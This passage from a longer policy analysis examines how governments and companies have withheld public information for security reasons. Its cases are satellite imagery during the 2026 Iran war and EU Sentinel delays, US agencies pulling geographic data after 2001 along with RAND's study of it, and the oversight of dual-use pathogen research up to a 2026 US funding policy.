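In March 2025 the US government withheld images from an ally, Ukraine. Ukrainian officials had been using a portal run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the successor to the agency that bought the Afghan pictures. The portal gives approved foreign users access to commercial images the US government has paid for. On March 7 Maxar, one of the suppliers, confirmed that the government had suspended the Ukrainian accounts.

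President Trump had paused military aid and intelligence sharing after a public quarrel with President Zelensky at the White House on February 28. The United States agreed to resume both after talks in Saudi Arabia on March 11, and Ukraine regained access to the portal soon afterwards.

The suspension was part of an effort to put pressure on Ukraine's government. Nobody had suggested that the images were too dangerous for Ukraine to see, so this was not a security exception in the usual sense. It showed that users have little protection when their access depends on another government's subscription. Ukraine could still buy images elsewhere, but it had no licence rule, deadline or appeal to invoke against the US government.

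### Planet Labs and the Iran war

Companies have also held back images without any known request. In late 2023, Planet Labs and other companies restricted or delayed detailed images of Gaza, according to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Forensic and Counter Forensic Approaches to International Law* (2025). Energy Daily reported that Planet delayed its images by 30 days. That November, US officials said they would not tell companies to stop.

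Planet, a California company, operates a large fleet of satellites and sells frequently updated images to governments, businesses and news organisations. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at US bases in the Gulf. Planet then restricted access to its images in stages.

| Announced in 2026 | Change | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | 96-hour delay | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
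| March 9 | 14-day delay | The same, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| April 4 | Indefinite hold on images taken since March 9 | Iran, the Gulf states and other conflict zones in the region |
| Early July | Access restored | Nearly 800 places in Iran |

In March Planet said the restrictions were its own decision. A spokesperson said in Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions* that the company had consulted experts inside and outside government, but no government entity had requested the 14-day delay. The aim was to stop adversaries from using the images to attack allied personnel and civilians.

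Planet gave a different account of the April hold. It told customers by email that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region indefinitely, as Shakil reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026). Planet said it would "voluntarily withhold" them until the war ended, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026). The Pentagon would not say whether it had made the request.

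The hold also covered images taken between March 9 and about March 21, which customers would already have been able to see under the 14-day delay it replaced. Planet began what it called "managed distribution", under which it would release images case by case for urgent, mission-critical needs or in the public interest.

Vantor, formerly Maxar, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. The company said it had for years reserved the right to tighten access during conflicts, and was now tightening it in parts of the Middle East. Its controls could limit who ordered new images or bought existing ones of places where US and allied forces were operating or where adversaries were attacking. This is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that the government had asked every provider. Perhaps officials did not need to ask Vantor, because its existing policy already did much of what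 they wanted. A third company, Satellogic, put Iran on a list of places subject to extra checks and limits on general sales, according to ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*.

Planet lifted part of the hold in early July. The best evidence is that BBC journalists used the restored images to examine damage around Isfahan and Bushehr. InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026), which relayed the BBC's report, says access returned for nearly 800 places in Iran, while limits remained for Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) put the release at roughly 250,000 images. The trade publication SatNews reported that access was restored across the whole Middle East, which the BBC's account contradicts.

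US attacks on Iran resumed on July 7. In late August, journalists were still short of images of Iran and Gaza, according to Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026). By November, Planet had restored only part of its Middle East coverage.

### How an enemy could use the pictures

Commercial satellite images can help an attacker locate aircraft and troops at a base before a missile strike and see afterwards what the missiles hit. They may have mattered more to Iran than to most countries, because within a week of the first strikes the United States announced that Iran's military space command had been destroyed. Рудич (2026), summarising a *New York Times* investigation in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*, wrote that data from foreign satellites had contributed to deadly strikes on US bases in the Gulf. If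 that is right, the danger was real, but the data in those cases did not come from American companies.

How long to withhold an image depends on how quickly it goes out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that the military value of an image of a parked aircraft halves every day. After four days it has a sixteenth of its original value, and after 14 days less than a ten-thousandth, so withholding it indefinitely protects almost nothing more than a 14-day hold would. If an image of a damaged hangar takes 30 days to lose half its value, it still has 72 percent after two weeks, and it would have to be withheld for several months before most of its value was gone.

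The short delays were therefore well suited to protecting moving ships, aircraft and troops. The indefinite hold mainly added protection for information that changes more slowly, such as which buildings the missiles had destroyed and how far repairs had got. An enemy could use that information to plan a second strike, but reporters also need it to check what a government says about its losses and targets.

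### What reporters lost

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied that the United States was involved. Investigators at several news organisations used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify it as probably an American Tomahawk missile. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) noted that, according to later press reports, a US military investigation also found the United States responsible.

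They could do this quickly because the strike came before Planet's restrictions. GIJN quoted Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, as saying that even a two-week delay leaves reporters less certain while events are still developing. If a similar strike had happened in late March, Planet's general customers might have waited until July to see the site, unless the company made an exception.

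Images also revealed American losses. On March 2 CNN published a picture of a smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six US service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike or the full death toll, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026). The next day the *New York Times* published a first survey of damage to US sites.

Newswav's *Satellite imagery restricted amid Iran conflict, report says* noted that this record led some analysts to suspect the government also wanted to hide its losses. The public evidence cannot settle the motive, because the same picture of a ruined hangar would help Iran choose its next target and embarrass the Pentagon, and officials have published no reasons that would let anyone tell the two motives apart. An independent decision-maker would be most useful in such cases. Under managed distribution,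 Planet judged the public interest itself, with no published deadline or appeal.

### What Iran and reporters could get elsewhere

Iran probably had a high chance of getting equivalent images anyway (s in the inequality given earlier). Articles of War's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026) describes how MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou founded in 2021, published images and analysis of US force movements during the war. The company appears to combine commercial images with AI and public tracking data on ships and aircraft. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped supplying images of some places, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered them.

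The hold may still have denied Iran some timely pictures, because Planet's satellites return to the same place more often than many competitors' do. A Chinese company might also sell only what its own government allowed. But these points support a short delay on images of moving forces much better than a hold lasting months.

Reporters also had substitutes, though worse ones. European commercial companies took on some of the demand. Older archived images still helped reporters identify where a video was filmed and what a building looked like before an attack, but they couldn't show new damage. In May the *Washington Post* counted at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment that Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed at US military sites. SatNews reported that the newspaper relied on satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published and independent analysts had verified.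 Iran therefore already had pictures of the damage, and American reporters depended on what it chose to publish.

The most important free substitute was Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. Its Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the ground with pixels 10 metres across, and its Sentinel-1 satellites use radar, which works at night and through cloud. Anyone can normally download the images within hours, but they are much less detailed than Planet's best. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who built a tool in 2023 to monitor destruction in Gaza, combined European images with sharp American ones. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reports that without the American pictures, analysts find it harder to tell what kind of building was destroyed or which weapon hit it.

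### The European delay

Washington asked the EU to delay those free images as well. The resulting order, the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), records each step:

1. On May 26, 2026, US authorities asked the EU's foreign policy chief to delay Sentinel images of part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours.
2. On June 10 a committee of member states' representatives supported the measure.
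3. On July 13 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, instructed the European Commission to apply the delay. It reasoned that other states or armed groups might use the images to threaten the interests of the EU, its members or their allies.

The decision lists the corners of the area, which enclose roughly 100,000 square kilometres of open sea. The United States was blockading Iran at sea at the time, so the aim was presumably to protect ships, and a one-day delay suits that purpose. The decision was much better defined than Planet's hold, since it named the legal basis, the decision-maker, the exact area and the length of the delay, but it gave no end date.

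On July 29 the Council of the EU's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) declared the publication of the decision null and void. Its wording cancelled only the publication, so the delay in releasing satellite images may have continued. InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026) reports that the Commission had just confirmed that the delay was in force with the agreement of all 27 foreign ministers.

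In October Bellingcat found further unannounced delays. Williams (2026) reported in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* that free European images of both areas were arriving about a day late. These delays had begun in March, and Bellingcat found others over the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden and the Gulf of Oman. A week later the Commission admitted to "restrictive measures" without confirming where they applied. A spokeswoman told Agence France-Presse that the EU does not publish such procedures unless the Council decides otherwise (Noovo Info, *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient*, 2026). If officials may keep the decisions made under a formal procedure secret, it can be almost as hard to examine as an informal request. Outsiders discovered these delays because the images eventually appeared with the time of capture attached.

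### What a voluntary request means

SatNews called the American restrictions "shutter control", but Planet said it was acting voluntarily at the government's request. Planet's statement is the better evidence, and it suggests that the arrangement was informal. Still, Planet was less free to refuse than an ordinary business would have been.

The US government licenses American imaging satellites and is also one of their operators' largest customers. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, awarded contracts to BlackSky, Maxar and Planet in what it called its largest commercial imagery effort. Рудич reported that US defence and intelligence agencies provided up to 59 percent of some operators' revenue. In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), Ballinger argued that any government pressure therefore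 "carries a lot of weight". A company could expect a refusal to hurt its chances of winning the next contract, even if no official threatened it. It might also comply because its executives agree that the pictures are dangerous, and an outsider cannot easily tell which reason mattered more.

Requests can also start well before a crisis. Рудич reported that intelligence officials had confirmed giving companies "guidance" on sensitive areas, and also reported blank patches over Edwards Air Force Base in California and over Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan. A company that knows what its customer wants may withhold images before anyone asks, as Planet said it did in March.

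Requests have clear advantages over orders for officials. No cabinet secretary has to sign a finding, keep the area small or set the shortest necessary period. Officials avoid a claim for compensation and a First Amendment lawsuit. They can also ask companies whose licences do not oblige them to obey an order, which was true of most licences in late 2021. These advantages come from avoiding the safeguards of the formal procedure. Whether safeguards are being avoided is also a question when AI companies submit models for "voluntary" government review.

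A reporter who lost access would have difficulty winning a lawsuit against the government. The *Vullo* ruling forbids coercion but allows officials to persuade. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that social media users who objected to government pressure on platforms lacked standing, because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause them future harm. Planet's customers would have better evidence because the company attributed the hold to the government, but Vantor's customers would have very little because Vantor said the policy was its own.

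### Responses in Congress and the press

No satellite company or customer is publicly known to have challenged the 2026 restrictions in court. The companies had strong commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government. News organisations could not be sure that a lawsuit would restore access to the images while they were still newsworthy.

The main public resistance came from the press. The BBC, CNN, Al Jazeera, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* were among the organisations concerned about losing the images. *Se si spengono i satelliti* (Columbro, 2026) reports that Joseph Clark, a journalist at the *Economist*, wrote in September that US pressure had slowed and sometimes limited the release of war images. The Pentagon and the National Reconnaissance Office declined to answer Ballinger and Toombs's questions about the requests. Bellingcat had more success in Europe,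 where its investigation led the Commission to acknowledge a practice it had not announced.

In the best-documented response from Congress, the House Intelligence Committee asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to draw up a new plan for regulating satellite companies that work with the government. Ballinger and Toombs warned that this could give officials more leverage over what the companies release. A written plan could also improve on private requests if it required officials to give reasons and set time limits, but the committee's request does not guarantee either.

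Articles of War argued that governments should, where feasible, put wartime limits into licence conditions or formal directions rather than leave them to each company's judgement. This would make clear who was responsible, but it would restrain officials only if they also stopped making private requests.

News organisations are meanwhile using more images from European and Asian suppliers and comparing them with ship and aircraft tracking data. Рудич reported that independent business consortia plan to launch their own imaging satellites in 2028. The Outer Space Treaty will still require a government to authorise and continually supervise each of those satellites.

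## Maps and geographic data taken offline after September 2001

In October 2001 the National Imagery and Mapping Agency stopped selling maps of military installations and its most detailed maps of other places in the United States, according to news reports collected by FAS (2001). It was also buying up satellite pictures of Afghanistan. Other agencies removed data on pipelines, reactors, water supplies and chemical plants from their websites, fearing that terrorists would use the data to choose targets and plan attacks. The agencies had published the data themselves, so they could withdraw it without relying on a licence condition or contract.

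### What the agencies removed

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took down reports on dangerous chemicals at 15,000 company sites. The reports included plans for evacuating the surrounding areas. Jim Makris, the agency's emergency coordinator, agreed that people had a right to know about the risks, but added that "unfortunately terrorists are people, too". People could still read the reports in EPA reading rooms if they showed identification.

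The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down its entire website, which had included the coordinates of 103 nuclear plants and detailed engineering drawings. On October 12, at the request of the US Geological Survey, the Government Printing Office told 335 libraries to destroy their copies of a Survey CD-ROM about the sources of large public water supplies. The *Right-to-Know Update* from OMB Watch, a group that monitors the federal government, reports that FBI agents visited some libraries in Arkansas to check that they had destroyed the disc and to ask who had used it.

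More than five months after the September 11 attacks, the government still had no official policy on what to remove or restore, and junior staff were making the decisions in most agencies. OMB Watch filed freedom of information requests for lists of the removed material and the criteria for removing it. The replies, which OMB Watch published, show how much the decisions varied. One EPA regional office deleted lists of water intakes and pipelines from its emergency plan, while two others left similar plans online. An EPA laboratory took down a program that simulates how chemicals spread through drinking water pipes, and headquarters told it the same day to put the program back. NASA had no inventory of what it had removed.

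Some removals also protected agencies or companies from criticism. A federal health agency withdrew a report that named no individual plant but found that security at chemical plants ranged "from fair to very poor". In March 2002 the White House urged agencies to withhold "sensitive but unclassified" information related to homeland security. Aftergood and Kelly (2002), in *Making Sense of Information Restrictions After September 11*, objected that nobody had defined "sensitive", so an agency could use the label to avoid scrutiny. They wanted a panel outside the agency to hear appeals.

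Few critics wanted everything restored. POGO, a watchdog group, accepted that the Energy Department should remove certain maps but asked it to restore most of its other material. Government Executive's *Agencies pull sensitive information from Web sites* (2001) quoted Gary Bass of OMB Watch as calling for "a rational plan". Researchers also lost time, and one told the Associated Press (2002) that his team had not expected to have to "cajole" officials for public information.

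### RAND's study of 629 datasets

The mapping agency, in partnership with the Geological Survey, asked the research organisation RAND to study the problem. Both agencies had withdrawn data. RAND's report, *Mapping the Risks* (2004), compared what attackers need with what agencies had published.

To find out what attackers need, one team planned imaginary attacks on an infrastructure facility, a military base and a large public gathering, and estimated the damage. The team found that attackers who lack information about one target can choose another target or a different weapon. Finding a target is easy, but planning an assault takes current details about guards, internal layout and the like, which published maps rarely contain. Attackers would more likely get these details by watching the site, or from engineering textbooks and people who know the industry.

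A second team searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found that 465 programmes and offices in 30 agencies and departments published geographic information. It selected the 629 of their datasets that looked most likely to contain sensitive details. The two teams then ranked each dataset by how useful it would be to an attacker and how easily the attacker could get the same information elsewhere.

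| Finding | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to get elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

The drop from 493 to 36 matters because the first figure came from experts in geographic data who had not yet considered what attackers need. Agency staff who removed anything that looked dangerous made much the same judgement as the experts had at that stage.

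An oil platform off California illustrates the next drop, from 36 to 4. A federal website gave the platform's position, the water depth and a photograph. RAND found the position and depth on commercial nautical charts, which ships need so they don't hit the platform. A diving magazine described swimming conditions around it, and an episode of *The X-Files* showed its interior. The researchers identified more than 300 such sources outside the federal government, according to RAND's press release *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004).

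The study also provides a rough check on whether agencies removed the right datasets. RAND identified 39 that agencies had withdrawn since the attacks. These included all four that RAND considered significant, meaning both useful to attackers and hard to replace. The other 35 ranked low or below in significance.

These figures are uncertain. The rankings reflect a small group's judgement, and RAND did not publish the detailed attack analyses behind them. Three of the four significant datasets, two on pipelines and one on nuclear plants, were no longer accessible, so RAND ranked them from descriptions. Other sensitive data may have been taken offline before the survey began in 2002. RAND concluded only that significant federal data, if they existed, were probably scarce, and did not rule out that published data could help an attacker. It also found no good way to measure the value of public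 access, so it could not say whether restricting even the four datasets was worthwhile.

Most importantly, RAND did not study what an attacker could learn by combining datasets. It left this out because it lacked time and its sponsor had not asked for it.

### The 2005 guidelines

In June 2005 the Federal Geographic Data Committee (FGDC), which coordinates mapping across federal agencies, turned RAND's approach into a 14-step procedure that any agency could follow. Its *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) allows an agency to restrict data only if they would help an attacker, are not available elsewhere, and would do more harm to security than good to the public. These tests roughly match the terms of the withholding inequality given earlier. The second test, whether the data are available elsewhere, is also the basis of the 2020 satellite tiers.

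The table below applies the procedure to a list of sites that store hazardous materials. The list includes the quantity at each site, updated daily, and the home addresses of managers and security staff. The dataset combines several of FGDC's examples, and the answers are illustrative.

| Step | Question or action | Answer for this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Did this agency create the data? If not, it follows the creator's instructions. | Yes, so this agency decides. |
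| 3 | Record each decision and the reasons for it. | The agency starts a record. |
| 4 | Would the data help someone choose a target or attack it? | Yes. A site's existence and location do not count as sensitive, but daily quantities and home addresses do. |
| 5 | Is the sensitive part hard to observe and unavailable elsewhere? | Yes. Anyone can see the buildings, but nobody else publishes the quantities or addresses together with the sites. |
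| 6 | Do the security costs outweigh the public benefit? | Yes, for the full version. Neighbours need to know about the chemicals, but not each day's stock or where the guards live. |
| 7 | If any answer in steps 4 to 6 is no, do not restrict the data. | The full version does not qualify. |
| 8 | Would altering the data reduce the risk and still serve the public? | Yes. The agency could give yearly averages and delete the addresses. |
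| 9 | May the agency alter them? | Yes, because no law requires it to publish the original. |
| 10 | Alter the data, then test the new version from step 4. | Yearly averages are much less useful to an attacker, so the answer at step 4 is now no. The agency publishes this version. |
| 11–12 | May the agency restrict the original? If not, can a senior official or lawyer give permission? | Yes. The agency still has to protect the original if it keeps it. |
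| 13 | Decide who may have the data and on what terms. | Fire and police departments may use the original but not pass it on. |
| 14 | If nobody has authority to restrict the data, stop. | This would apply if a right-to-know law required the agency to release everything. |

Step 6 is the hardest. Information about a site with 50,000 pounds of a chemical is more useful to an attacker than information about one with 20 pounds, but it is also more useful to a family deciding where to live. The guidelines give no formula for comparing these interests. Agencies can often avoid the choice by altering the data, as in the example, so steps 8 to 10 are probably the most useful part of the procedure.

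The FGDC also warned that security advisers may overestimate the risk and are unlikely to know how much information is available elsewhere. This is good advice, but the guidelines provide no way to enforce it. They gave agencies no new powers and created no appeals process of their own. The agency that wants to withhold the data also decides whether its reasons are good enough. The FGDC acknowledged that decisions will need to change over time, but it set no date for reviewing any particular restriction.

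### The shuttle elevation data

A restriction without a review date can easily outlast its reason. In February 2000, a project run by NASA and the mapping agency used radar on the space shuttle *Endeavour* to measure the height of about 80 percent of the Earth's land in 11 days. The most detailed data give a height roughly every 30 metres. The government published these data for the United States, but for most of the world it released only a height every 90 metres, which is one-ninth as many points.

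Accurate elevation data can help a military plan low-level flights or guide missiles, so the government had a plausible reason to keep the finer data from foreign forces. But scientists also use such data to predict floods and landslides, and a 90-metre grid can miss a levee or a narrow river channel. The loss was greatest in poorer countries that had no good surveys of their own, and their people had no say in the restriction.

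By 2009 the case for withholding the data was much weaker. That year NASA and Japan's economy ministry released a free 30-metre elevation map of nearly all the world's land, made from satellite images. It contained more errors than the shuttle data, but a foreign military could download it. The White House did not announce the release of the finer shuttle data until September 2014, more than 14 years after the flight. A rule requiring officials to justify the restriction again every few years would probably have ended it sooner.

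### The mosaic argument

According to what lawyers call the mosaic argument, pieces of information that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. RAND left out such combinations. In January 2002 an FBI centre warned that the internet had made "seemingly isolated information quickly and easily retrievable", and that people around the world were viewing information useful for attacks on American infrastructure.

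The argument is sometimes right. For example, one map might show a city's water mains, another might show which pumping station supplies each district, and a maintenance notice might say that a station's backup pump is broken. Together they would show where and when an attack would do the most damage. RAND thought that information for finding targets is easy to get, and that hidden weak points of this kind are the main exception.

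But the mosaic argument can also justify withholding almost anything, because any fact might be dangerous when combined with others, and nobody can check every combination. RAND's 629 datasets alone form 197,506 pairs and more than 41 million groups of three. If an official only has to say that some combination might be dangerous, nobody can ever prove the official wrong. US courts have often accepted such claims. In 2003 a federal appeals court let the Justice Department withhold the names of people detained after the September 11 attacks, partly because a complete list might help terrorists work out how the investigation was proceeding.

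The US order on classification contains a better version. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an additional connection that the separate items do not, and that connection itself meets the test for secrecy. Officials could apply the same limit to public data by naming the other pieces, stating what the combination would reveal, and checking whether an attacker could get the withheld piece elsewhere. RAND similarly recommended that analysts consider how an attacker would specifically use the pieces. Under FGDC's guidelines, an agency that creates a combined dataset should assess it separately and consult whoever supplied any sensitive parts.

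RAND examined some combinations of data that agencies had already made. One federal housing website combined census and EPA data to show how many people lived near facilities that handled toxic chemicals. RAND found this information too general to matter and easy to replace, although it sounds useful to an attacker. The example suggests that officials should test a combination before they restrict it.

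The OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in January 2019, makes publication in open, machine-readable formats the default for federal data. Under its security exception, the guidance that the White House budget office writes for agencies must take account of security, including the risk that a dataset harmless on its own becomes dangerous when someone combines it with other available information. The Act thus adopts the mosaic argument, but it does not require an agency to identify the other information, show that the combination reveals anything new, or set a date for reconsidering.

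## Pathogen research and sequences since 2001

The mapping agencies withdrew data before studying the risk. For research on pathogens, the microbes that cause disease, two expert panels considered whether to restrict publication before the government did so. Both advised against it, even though letters containing anthrax had killed five people in the United States in the autumn of 2001.

### Two reports in 2004

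The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) proposed that experts review worrying experiments before they begin. It listed seven "experiments of concern", such as work that makes a microbe more lethal or a vaccine useless. The biosafety committees that already oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 US institutions would review these experiments, and a new national board would advise the government. The panel wanted scientists and journals, rather than officials, to screen papers, according to a summary by the Online Ethics Center. It reasoned that regulating only American researchers would have little effect because biological knowledge and tools were so widespread. In February 2003, a group of editors and scientists had already announced that they would change or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit.

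The second report, the National Research Council's *Seeking Security* (2004), concluded that scientists and the public should keep unrestricted access to the genomes of disease-causing microbes, because access helps people fight both bioterrorism and natural disease. The benefit had just been shown in the SARS outbreak of 2003, when laboratories posted the new virus's genome within weeks of identifying it and others used it to develop tests. A US restriction would also have achieved little, because public databases in the United States, Europe and Japan exchanged their sequences every day. In the inequality given earlier, B was large and s was close to 1.

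### The 1918 influenza virus

The new board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), swore in its members in June 2005. It could only advise, and it had its first hard case within months. Government scientists had sequenced the last part of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed perhaps 50 million people, and had reconstructed the virus to learn why it was so deadly. *Nature* was about to publish the sequence, and *Science* a paper on the reconstructed virus.

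Days before publication, the Secretary of Health and Human Services asked the board to look at the work. The board voted unanimously for publication and asked only for an added explanation of the benefits to public health. Both papers appeared that October. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote afterwards that he would have published even if the board had objected, unless the government had classified the paper. The technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy wrote in the *New York Times* that publication was extremely foolish, and compared the genome to the design of a weapon of mass destruction.

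The episode only partly tested the system, because the board had very little time and agreed with the authors. It did not show what would happen if the board disagreed.

### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the several hundred people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from one person to another. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led separate teams studying whether it could become more contagious. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both projects. Fouchier's team found that an altered H5N1 virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Kawaoka's team found the same for a hybrid virus containing an H5N1 gene. In 2011, Fouchier sent a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent one to *Nature*.

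At the government's request, NSABB reviewed the manuscripts that autumn. In December it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government passed this on as a request. The journals were willing to consider it only if officials created a way to share the missing details with scientists and health agencies that had a real need for them. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting a year.

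Nobody found a workable way to share the details selectively. Officials would have had to decide who qualified, in which countries, and who would vet them. Hundreds of people might have had a good claim to see the details, and one leak would have defeated the purpose. US law also made selective sharing harder. Details that the authors sent privately to foreign colleagues would not have counted as published, so they could have needed export licences, and copies in government files might have been open to freedom of information requests.

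In February the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, most of them influenza specialists. They advised publishing both papers in full after a delay, during which scientists would explain the work to the public and review laboratory safety. They thought the results would help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that no system for selective access could be ready soon. They also worried that countries such as Indonesia, which had supplied virus samples on the understanding that they would share in the benefits, might stop if rich countries kept the results from them. The weakness of this advice was that specialists tend to value their own field's results highly. NSABB's members came from a wider range of disciplines, although few of them were influenza experts.

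The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts, and also received a classified briefing. This time it voted as follows:

| Paper | For full publication | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Kawaoka (*Nature*) | 18 | 0 |
| Fouchier (*Science*) | 12 | 6 |

By then, the revised papers explained the public health value better, and Fouchier's made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it, contrary to some alarming press reports. Members had also learned that selective sharing was impractical, so the choice was between full publication and something close to suppression. One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had arranged a one-sided meeting to get the result they wanted. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

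In the 14 years since publication, nobody has publicly linked either paper to an attack or accident. That is weak evidence that publication was safe, because the board was worried about an unlikely catastrophe, which would probably not have happened yet even if the risk were real.

### Why classification did not fit

Under the 1985 directive, officials who wanted to control federally funded research were supposed to classify it. Kennedy had invited them to do so in 2005. In 2011 classification was almost useless, for several reasons:

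- The US order on classification bars officials from classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. It also reaches only government information, a doubtful description of results from university grants.
- One of the laboratories was in the Netherlands, where a US classification stamp would not bind staff who had no American clearance.
- The work was finished. Fouchier had described it at a conference in Malta that September, and reviewers and colleagues had read the manuscripts.
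- The people who most needed the details were health officials and virologists in countries with infected birds. Very few of them could have obtained a US security clearance.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had a stronger legal tool. A European Union regulation controls exports of dual-use goods and technology, and its list includes dangerous bird flu viruses and some of the know-how for making them. Dutch officials told Fouchier that sending his revised manuscript to *Science*, in Washington, was an export and needed a licence. The regulation exempts "basic scientific research" and information in the public domain, and Fouchier thought both exemptions applied. He first said he would send the paper without permission, even though he risked prison, but then applied under protest. The government granted the licence in late April 2012.

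Erasmus Medical Center still went to court to establish that it had never needed a licence. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The court read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation was meant to stop the spread of weapons. It held that the research was not basic because it had a practical aim, and that the paper went beyond what was already public. European virologists protested that the ruling could require licences for many ordinary papers. An appeals court annulled the decision in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the question of whether such papers need a licence remains unsettled.

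The ruling reversed the default of openness for listed pathogens. US export rules generally let authors send manuscripts to journals without a licence. On the Haarlem court's reading, an author needed permission before making the work public, as Joseph Meyer had argued to the IEEE in 1977. The Dutch case also shows that a licence requirement achieves little when officials have no clear test for refusing. Dutch officials required a licence for the paper but allowed its publication, and the dispute over whether they had the power to require one lasted three years.

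### From reviewing papers to reviewing grants

The dispute convinced US officials that they had intervened too late. By the time anyone reviews a finished paper, the altered virus exists and several people know how to make it. On March 29, 2012, the day NSABB began its second review, the government issued the first of several policies for reviewing experiments earlier.

| Date | Policy | What it covered | Who decided |
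|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Oversight of "dual use research of concern" | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins | Funding agencies |
| September 2014 | Duties for institutions | The same | Universities, then the agency |
| October 2014 to December 2017 | Funding pause | Some work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Agency heads, who could grant exceptions |
| December 2017 | Health department framework | Work expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous | A department panel, then the funding agency |
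| May 2024 | Combined policy | A broader version of both earlier categories | Institutions, agencies and departments |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | "Dangerous gain-of-function research" | Agencies, which had to end or suspend funding |
| July 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Seven outcomes, with any biological agent | One national review body, then the agency |

The 2012 policy still addressed publication. If a project's risks could not otherwise be reduced, an agency could classify the work, stop funding it, or ask the researchers to remove details voluntarily. Voluntary removal had just failed and classification rarely suits such work, so ending funding became the main tool.

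The 2014 pause followed a series of accidents in government laboratories, in which workers might have been exposed to anthrax and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox. It stopped 21 projects, and NIH later let 10 of them continue. Under the 2017 framework that ended the pause, the health department's panel had reviewed only three projects by early 2023. The department approved two of them, including new work by Fouchier and Kawaoka, without announcing it, and the public found out from a report in *Science* in 2019. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favours strict limits on such research, and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby objected that the panel had published neither its reasoning nor its members' names.

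The Belfer Center (2026) describes the 2024 policy as an attempt to make the rules consistent across agencies and to define gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability, more clearly. President Trump signed an order to replace the policy on May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than 14 months.

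### The rule in late 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) replaces all earlier policies. It forbids federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or easier to spread, weakening the protection that vaccines give, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The government, which paid to reconstruct the 1918 virus, would therefore probably refuse to fund that project now. The policy also bans funding for life science research in countries of concern and for "mirror" organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

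A proposal that might produce one of the outcomes goes through four steps:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project could qualify. If it could, the scientist and a committee at the institution weigh its risks and benefits.
2. If the agency wants to fund the project, they write a full assessment and a plan for making sure that the prohibited result does not occur.
3. A single national review body, which officials call independent although its members may include officials, makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.
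4. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

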